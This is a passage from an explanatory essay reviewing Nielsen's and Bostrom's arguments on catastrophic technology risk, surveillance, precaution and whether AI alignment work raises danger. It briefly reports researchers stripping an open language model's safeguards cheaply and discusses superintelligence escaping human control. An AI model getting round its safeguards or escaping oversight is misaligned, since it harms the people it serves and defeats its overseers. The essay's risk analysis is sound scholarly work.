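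According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Snyder-Beattie, his team thinks the plan could reduce the worst biological risks by at least half. He puts the chance of a biological catastrophe causing human extinction within our lifetimes at 1 to 3 per cent, so halving it would be a large gain for a modest price. Both figures are judgements, since nobody can test the whole plan against a real attacker.

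Safer buildings protect people even if they do nothing themselves. Air filters, for instance, clean the air for everyone in a room. Nielsen mentions a more extreme possibility, that a rich society might be able to secure all its buildings if biological disasters became common or severe enough. Laboratories designed to contain dangerous germs cost roughly $1,000 a square foot, which is within a small multiple of the price of property in San Francisco. Nielsen believes Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, suggested the idea first.

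Nielsen is partly joking and doesn't want everyone to live in a laboratory. At that price, 500 square feet for each American would cost about $170 trillion, more than five times what the American economy produces in a year. Filters and better ventilation are much more realistic, especially if builders add them when they replace or renovate buildings. Still, the comparison shows that a great deal of protection is physically possible, even if people would pay for the most expensive kind only in desperate circumstances.

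Hannu Rajaniemi, the chief executive of Red Queen Bio, has proposed wearable devices that detect a threat in the environment and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. This could shorten the delay between a new danger and protection against it from years to moments. The idea is still speculative, and an attacker who took control of such devices might do enormous harm. Masks and filters are less ambitious, but an attacker could do little damage with them.

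There is little direct evidence here about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in biology. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, nobody was trying to detect or stop an outbreak. A study comparing the two would have to give attackers and defenders the same tools and measure how many attacks succeeded.

### Putting protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a general strategy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect against existential risks. This can help even if somebody will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of invention matters. Nielsen gives the example of whether an effective missile shield arrives before or after many countries have long-range nuclear missiles.

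Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and a protection against it in 2050, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each unprotected year. The total risk over the ten years is about 9.6 per cent. If people delayed the technology by five years and developed the protection five years sooner, both would arrive in 2045 and there would be no unprotected years. Nobody would have to prevent the technology forever.

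Some of Bostrom's recommendations are easy to accept. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes, and discourage work on biological weapons and on methods that would let one person drastically alter the climate. His advice that researchers think carefully before advancing machines that make DNA is harder to accept, because those machines are useful for much ordinary medical research.

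Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related proposal in 2023, called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants people to develop technologies that favour defence, and he prefers protections that don't concentrate power in a central authority. He emphasises building more than slowing things down. Nielsen sees considerable overlap with Bostrom's principle. Buterin pays more attention than Bostrom to making protective work profitable, but Nielsen thinks neither has worked out how to do that.

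Both strategies require people to tell protective work from dangerous work, and the history of refrigeration shows how badly this can go wrong. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers replaced it with chemicals called CFCs, which were much safer in a kitchen, so people at the time had good reason to consider them protective. Scientists took decades to understand that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer.

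An invention can also protect and endanger people at the same time. Asteroid deflection and research on more dangerous influenza viruses are two examples. A missile shield might protect a country, but it could also tempt its leaders to strike first, because they would have less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen raises a similar concern about the methods AI companies use to make their systems obey users and avoid offensive answers. Those methods make the systems safer to use but also easier to sell, so they may speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

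It is easier to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones by asking what the worst owner could do with each. A murderer gains almost nothing from a mask, an air filter or a smoke detector. The question is much harder to answer for basic research or a general-purpose AI, since nobody knows everything that either will make possible. Differential development is therefore a better guide to which products to fund than to which parts of science to pursue.

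### Who pays for shared safety

Companies often make their products safer without much outside pressure when accidents harm their own customers. The first commercial jet airliner, the De Havilland Comet, had several fatal crashes. Its sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned from its mistakes. Over the past 50 years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fifty-fold. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single thing he would change. He said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it.

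Companies are much worse at preventing harm that falls on other people or takes decades to appear. Suppose an air filter costs the owner of a building $10 and is worth $1 to each of the 50 people who use the building, including the owner. The filter is worth $50 in total, but an owner who considers only personal benefit won't buy it. Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. People left to themselves usually buy too little of such goods. Protection against a pandemic has this problem on a global scale, because many of the people it would save live in other countries or haven't been born.

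Businesses sometimes support shared safety, and protection arrives much sooner when somebody powerful expects to profit from it. DuPont, then the world's largest maker of CFCs, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade before it supported replacing CFCs. It stood to gain from selling the new chemicals, and other manufacturers followed. Car companies, by contrast, opposed seat-belt laws for years.

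One standard remedy is to tax companies for the harm they impose on others, and Nielsen suggests considering an "AI danger tax". The rate would be hard to set. Even for carbon dioxide, which people can measure, Nielsen notes that three recent American administrations put the harm from a tonne at roughly $50, under $10 and over $200. A danger that may lie hidden in a system nobody fully understands would be far harder to price. If the system could end humanity, the right tax would be large enough to amount to a ban.

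Nielsen also finds some encouragement in past agreements on nuclear weapons, air pollution and the ozone layer. He thinks people respond better when they expect a worse threat, but they first have to agree that it exists. Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer, but they have much less to measure for a possible future weapon, so companies and governments can more easily put off paying for protection.

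### Dangers without a defence

All these strategies assume that defence is possible. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against, whatever antibodies people have or other technologies they develop.

Nielsen's clearest example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the surface of the Earth. No building code would help, so the only protection would be to avoid the branches of science that lead to it. He finds this logically possible but implausible. He is more worried about tiny machines that copy themselves and spread out of control, often called "grey goo". He argues that something similar has happened at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

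These events show that things that copy themselves can transform a planet. They are weak evidence that anyone could build a machine that people could not stop, because both changes took very long periods and nobody was there to resist them. Nielsen adds that dominant recipes, if easy to discover, would help explain why astronomers see no other civilisations, though intelligent life may just be rare.

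If a dominant recipe exists, it limits how far defence can reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a world with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, 8 percentage points might come from dangers that people can defend against and 2 from a dominant recipe. Defences that stop nine-tenths of the first kind would reduce the total risk to 2.8 per cent, and perfect defences would still leave 2 per cent.

A dominant recipe would also weaken Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth brings protections sooner. There would be no protection to develop, so faster research in that field would only bring the danger sooner.

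People could still survive by never finding the recipe, or by keeping it from anyone who would use it. But the same research might also lead to cures or cheap energy, and people would have to keep the secret far longer than the five years or so that von Neumann thought possible.

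## What governments and researchers could do

The surest protection against an invention that nobody can defend against is never to make it. This acts on premise 1 because it keeps the worst thing people can do from getting worse, at least through that invention. Applied to all technology, the policy would mean giving up far too much. Von Neumann thought prohibition "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age", and Bostrom counts a permanent halt as an existential catastrophe. But Bostrom thinks it sensible to give up particular lines of research that bring great danger and little benefit.

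### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be a copy of an ordinary one with every molecule reversed. Nielsen recounts that some scientists believe immune systems would not recognise it, and that it could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. Several biologists had been working on basic parts of it out of curiosity. In December 2024 they joined colleagues in publishing a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, and publicly abandoned the work.

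Katarzyna Adamala and her co-authors asked scientists not to try to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, without strong evidence that the organisms would be safe. They did not ask anyone to give up mirror-image molecules, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2025 participants at a biotechnology meeting at Asilomar in California called on scientists not to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution.

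Scientists then argued about where the research should stop. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who builds mirror-image molecules, wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were still far out of reach, and defended work on the molecules. A limit is hard to set because a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins would help produce medicines but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

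Scientists could agree fairly easily not to make mirror bacteria because little would be lost. No patient depended on the bacteria, no company sold them, and most of the expected benefits came from molecules that researchers could go on making. The people who had to stop were also those best placed to judge the danger. Few technologies meet all these conditions, and a general-purpose one meets hardly any of them. A moratorium also binds only those who accept it. If advances in biology make the work easy enough for thousands of people to do, an agreement that holds among a few specialist laboratories may fail.

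A researcher who quits dangerous work alone usually does less to reduce the danger than one who organises other scientists. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project when it became clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb. He knew that leaving would not stop the Allies from building one. But in the 1950s he co-founded the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which Nielsen credits with helping to bring about the nuclear treaties.

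### Deciding who has access

Most useful technologies are too valuable to abandon, so governments and companies more often limit who can use them, which acts on premise 2. In the simple model of misuse, cutting the number of people with a dangerous power from a million to a thousand lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe from 9.5 to 0.01 per cent. It also prevents whatever good the other 999,000 people would have done with that power.

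Control of fissile material shows how well this can work. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design so simple that he refused to describe it. McPhee published the remark in 1974, and according to Nielsen it prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs themselves. As far as anybody knows, nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because fissile material is still so hard to get.

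The drawback of limiting nuclear weapons to a few states is that it treats countries unequally. Nielsen calls the nuclear states a "cartel", and they keep weapons that they want no other country to have. Countries without these weapons accept inspections of their civilian reactors and have to trust the nuclear states to behave responsibly.

Biology has no single scarce ingredient, but many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the DNA of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Honest researchers lose some time and privacy as a result. These checks fail if a customer can go to a company that doesn't do them, or buy a machine and make the DNA privately. Bostrom therefore suggests that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA as a service, instead of machines being sold to anybody. He also suggests checking the backgrounds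 of staff in some laboratories and discouraging amateur work, perhaps through licences.

He regards these measures as partial protection. They would help most if a new danger at first required expert skill and special equipment, because careful hiring might then delay a disaster for several years while people prepared other defences. The measures would also give a few suppliers a great deal of power over biology. A supplier could raise its prices, turn away a rival's orders or learn what every laboratory was working on.

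AI companies can restrict access to their own products in a similar way. For example, a company with an AI system that is extremely good at finding software flaws could let a small group of testers use its full ability and give everyone else a version that refuses advanced requests of this type.

Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software, so the restriction holds back both. It may still favour defenders if the testers find flaws and fix them before attackers get an equally capable system. But a hospital or small firm outside the group of testers has to rely on others for protection, and a private company decides who belongs to the group. The advantage also lasts only until a rival offers the same ability to everyone. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to copy, its safeguards may hardly matter. According to Nielsen, a team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt undid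 the safeguards of one such language model for only a few hundred dollars.

The simple model also leaves out a danger that restriction creates, because it treats the thousand people who keep access as independent. If they all work for one government or company, a single order from its leaders could turn all their power to the same bad use.

### Watching everyone

Restricting access to ingredients cannot work when they are already everywhere, as with the imaginary bombs made of glass, metal and batteries. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are ready to die. Even if changing people's motives halved the number who would destroy civilisation, Bostrom estimates that the risk from weapons that are easy to make might fall by only 5 or 10 per cent.

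His reason is that nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require. Suppose the number is somewhere between one and a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people makes a difference only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of a power of ten out of six, so halving has about a 5 per cent chance of making a difference.

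The remaining option is to stop people before they act. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, so states would have to watch everybody closely enough to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI systems analyse the recordings and alert a "freedom officer" if they detect something suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and machines monitor the officers for abuse.

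Bostrom calculates that the surveillance system would cost $140 a year for each person, less than 1 per cent of world output. It might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes. The more serious harms would be to freedom. He accepts that the system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everybody. People who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying anything provocative. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these harms, only that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason in favour of the system.

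The system could also fail at its main task. If one person in a million wants to destroy civilisation, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Suppose the system catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It then flags about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter it catches. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities the public might accept the jailing of a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even to meet that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000. It would also still miss 80 plotters, which is far too many if one is enough to destroy civilisation.

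A state may not be able to wait until the danger is obvious, because a reliable system would take years to build and there might be only days between the publication of a dangerous discovery and its first use. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. To reduce that risk, several independent bodies might each have to approve any use of the system, and officials might see only the information they needed. He also suggests that building a careful system in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a much worse one in a crisis. That is possible, but the frightened government could just as easily take over the careful system.

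### Governing the world

Domestic surveillance leaves the states themselves unsupervised. Bostrom notes that more control at home may even have made wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their people. He thinks that when states have strong reasons to strike first, they need an authority above them. This authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary to make sure none rebuilt them. It might also keep some weapons of its own in case a state tried to rebuild.

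A global authority of this kind would address the incentives in premise 2. It would also address premise 4, because it could make every country contribute its share to a common protection. Some dangers would require both global governance and surveillance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. On Bostrom's reasoning, the rest of the world would have good grounds to object, and a global authority could make the country comply.

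Giving a world government such powers would also create serious risks. Competition between states lets people see which ways of living and governing work better. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never allow anybody to try an alternative. The argument for such an authority also does not guarantee that it would be legitimate. Bostrom acknowledges that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

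But states would most likely never agree to it. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers knew they might destroy each other. Giving up most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and, Bostrom estimates, might also have saved them more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Narrower agreements, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, have done better, and an inspectorate for one technology doesn't require a world government.

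### A tyranny that nobody could end

Past tyrannies ended because the dictator died, the people rebelled or another country won a war. A world government with total surveillance would have no foreign enemies and could find rebels before they met. Such a tyranny might last as long as humanity does, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Either choice therefore risks irreversible harm. Suppose civilisation faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and a surveillance system would cut this to 2 per cent but might lead to permanent tyranny. If such a tyranny would make the future worthless, the system is worth having only if the chance of tyranny is below about 8 per cent. This limit rises to about 16 per cent if life under the tyranny would be half as good as it would otherwise have been, and falls to about 4 per cent if it would be as bad as an ordinary future is good. Governments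 have become tyrannical many times, so a chance of several per cent doesn't seem far-fetched.

The essay in defence of Enlightenment values goes beyond arguing for faster invention and claims that Bostrom's world state would probably increase existential risk. It argues that a state can prevent every dangerous invention only if it stays in power, so it would have to crush all opposition. The state would also have reason to suppress harmless inventions that might make its rivals rich, since merchants and industrialists once used new wealth to take power from landowners. And it would search for black balls, because it would want the most destructive weapons for itself.

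The essay also argues that governments often fail to use the powers they already have. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful and harm the environment, but most countries still pay large ones because they benefit a small, well-organised group. A world government would face the same pressures, and the cost of each favour would be spread across even more taxpayers. Rules on dangerous technology can also restrain the wrong people. If an international body banned the use of lasers to enrich uranium, companies that wanted to produce electricity would obey, but a state that wanted bombs might not.

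Some readers objected that the essay treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation, and that strong powers might be temporary or cover only a few activities. Its author replied that nobody has explained how to take such powers back. This reply is strong, and past emergencies give it some support. The essay is weaker where it offers vaccines and protective equipment as alternatives to surveillance. People should try these first, but Bostrom's case for surveillance concerns dangers that such protection can't stop.

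Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher who might have been expected to side with the essay, wrote in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) that existential risk had given him the first argument against liberty that he found hard to answer. He thinks the argument supports "a pretty intrusive state" but, despite his title, sees no interesting case for banning criticism of the government or sending people to camps. He asked his readers to find a good reply to the argument.

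In "The Case for Tyranny", Mike Huemer considered tight restrictions on particular technologies, and also a world in which everybody can see what everybody else is doing and step in if someone is about to destroy it. He insisted that government officials should be watched too. He left the last item on his list blank for "a better alternative". In *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter replied that universal monitoring would create a single point of failure, and that the people who ran it would answer to nobody. Watching officials is meant to hold them accountable, but it would work only if ordinary people could also remove those they saw abusing the system.

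In 2023, Nielsen took up Bostrom's proposal and asked whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. Such a system, which he called "provably beneficial surveillance", would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much freedom and privacy as they have today. He used "provably" loosely, to mean very strong guarantees, including mathematical proof where possible.

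Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet he thinks companies like Apple have done surprisingly little harm with such knowledge, which he found somewhat encouraging. Most surveillance systems have also had little outside oversight and no competition, so there may be obvious improvements that nobody has tried.

By 2026, Nielsen could cite some partial examples. With one kind of encryption, a company could check a DNA order for dangerous sequences without learning what the customer had ordered. With a related method, an inspector could confirm facts about a nuclear warhead without learning its design. Nielsen wants these protections to come from mathematics or the laws of nature, because a system that depends on trusting its operators will fail if they are untrustworthy.

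He admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system this way. The examples work because each answers one precise question, such as whether an order matches a list. People would still have to decide what belongs on the list and what the police may do after a match, because mathematics can't settle those questions, and a tyrant would want to control both decisions. The idea is still more attractive than a freedom tag, because a system that can answer only one question is much harder to turn against a government's critics.

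### How much precaution

All these policies have a definite cost now and are meant to prevent a harm that may never come. People often justify such policies by the precautionary principle, which has very different forms. The weak form that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anybody would disagree, since people insure their houses without being certain of a fire. But it gives little guidance, because it leaves open which measures are worth their cost.

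Under a strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody may start an activity that could do serious harm until they have shown that it is safe. This would certainly forbid the sale of the wish-granting device, and perhaps also the early use of electricity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precautions, because they carry risks too. A regulator who keeps a medicine off the market until its maker proves it harmless endangers patients the medicine would have cured. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. The strong form seems to give clear advice only because people overlook the dangers of not acting.

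In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed narrower principles in its place. When a harm is irreversible, people should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, which is the option value that Arrow and Fisher described. When a harm is catastrophic, regulators should take it seriously even if it is unlikely, and account for its full size. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, it may be reasonable to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. He would still weigh the precaution's costs and any new dangers it creates.

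These principles pass the test better than the strong form, but not in every case. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation, but would remove another danger that has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so. The strong form forbids both using the technology and banning it. Maximin gives no answer either, because the worst outcome is the same whether or not people use it. Comparing the probabilities favours using the technology, because that halves the risk.

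Precaution therefore gives the clearest advice when nearly all the terrible outcomes are on one side, as with mirror bacteria, where choosing not to create them means losing some research and perhaps a few medicines. Its advice is less clear for worldwide surveillance, which might prevent one irreversible harm and cause another. In such cases, Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm favours measures that people can undo, such as a moratorium or a surveillance law that lapses unless governments renew it. However, temporary measures may not be enough against a danger that lasts for centuries, which needs protection that does not lapse.

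### Whether obedient AI makes people safer

Many researchers who worry about artificial intelligence have tried to make AI systems do what people intend, work they call alignment. Nielsen argues that much of this work is making the danger worse. He thinks the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence would confer, which would be dangerous whether people or machines controlled it. If one company built an obedient system, others would follow, and each system would obey different people.

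His other complaint is that alignment brings this power sooner, because obedient systems are easier to sell. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, which quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. This made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and its success helped start a race for superintelligence that has attracted enormous sums of money.

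Nielsen thinks alignment is probably necessary but is only part of making superintelligence safe. He clarified this in a postscript after some critics took him to mean that nobody should align AI. He compared alignment to weight training for a swimmer who needs stronger arms to reach the Olympics. Some of it will help, but a swimmer who thinks about nothing else will end up with a poor stroke.

Nielsen therefore argues that people who want to help should work on governance, defences outside the AI companies, or a pause. Companies already pay well for alignment because it improves their products, so one more researcher adds less by working on alignment than on shared protection. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

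Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, raised what may be the best objection, which is that a single AI system might end up in control of the whole world. Nobody could then defend against it or balance its power, so almost everything would depend on its goals, and alignment would be the main aim after all. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one aim among several, and that plenty of people will always be working on it. He thinks their work has probably made a single dominant system less likely but has also brought the possibility closer, though he admits the matter is very complicated.

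Paul Christiano, who began developing reinforcement learning from human feedback in the mid-2010s, defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that it had sped up AI only modestly, since other people would soon have found ways to make language models useful. In his view, if researchers had held the technique back, people would have underestimated what the models could do, and progress might later have come in a more sudden jump. He also thought researchers needed to try simple methods before they could work on the harder problems. Nielsen calls the essay thoughtful but unconvincing.

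The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without alignment work, which nobody can observe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent risk that superintelligence escapes control and destroys civilisation, and an independent 10 per cent risk that people use it to do so. The total risk is 19 per cent. If alignment work halves the first risk and leaves the second alone, the total falls to 14.5 per cent. The work does harm overall only if it brings superintelligence sooner and so raises the risk from misuse above about 14.7 per cent.

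An increase of almost half is possible if institutions badly need the lost time, but one more researcher's contribution seems unlikely to cause it. Nielsen's claim that obedience leaves the second risk in place is more convincing. Even if alignment removed the first risk completely, the total in this example would still be 10 per cent.

Institutions such as the rule of law and democracy have helped people live with far more destructive power than their ancestors had, but Nielsen thinks it foolish to assume that governance will again improve fast enough. He advises people to build defences outside the AI companies, but acknowledges that they will rely more and more on AI to do so, which will probably strengthen those companies too. He asks anyone who knows how to avoid this to tell him.
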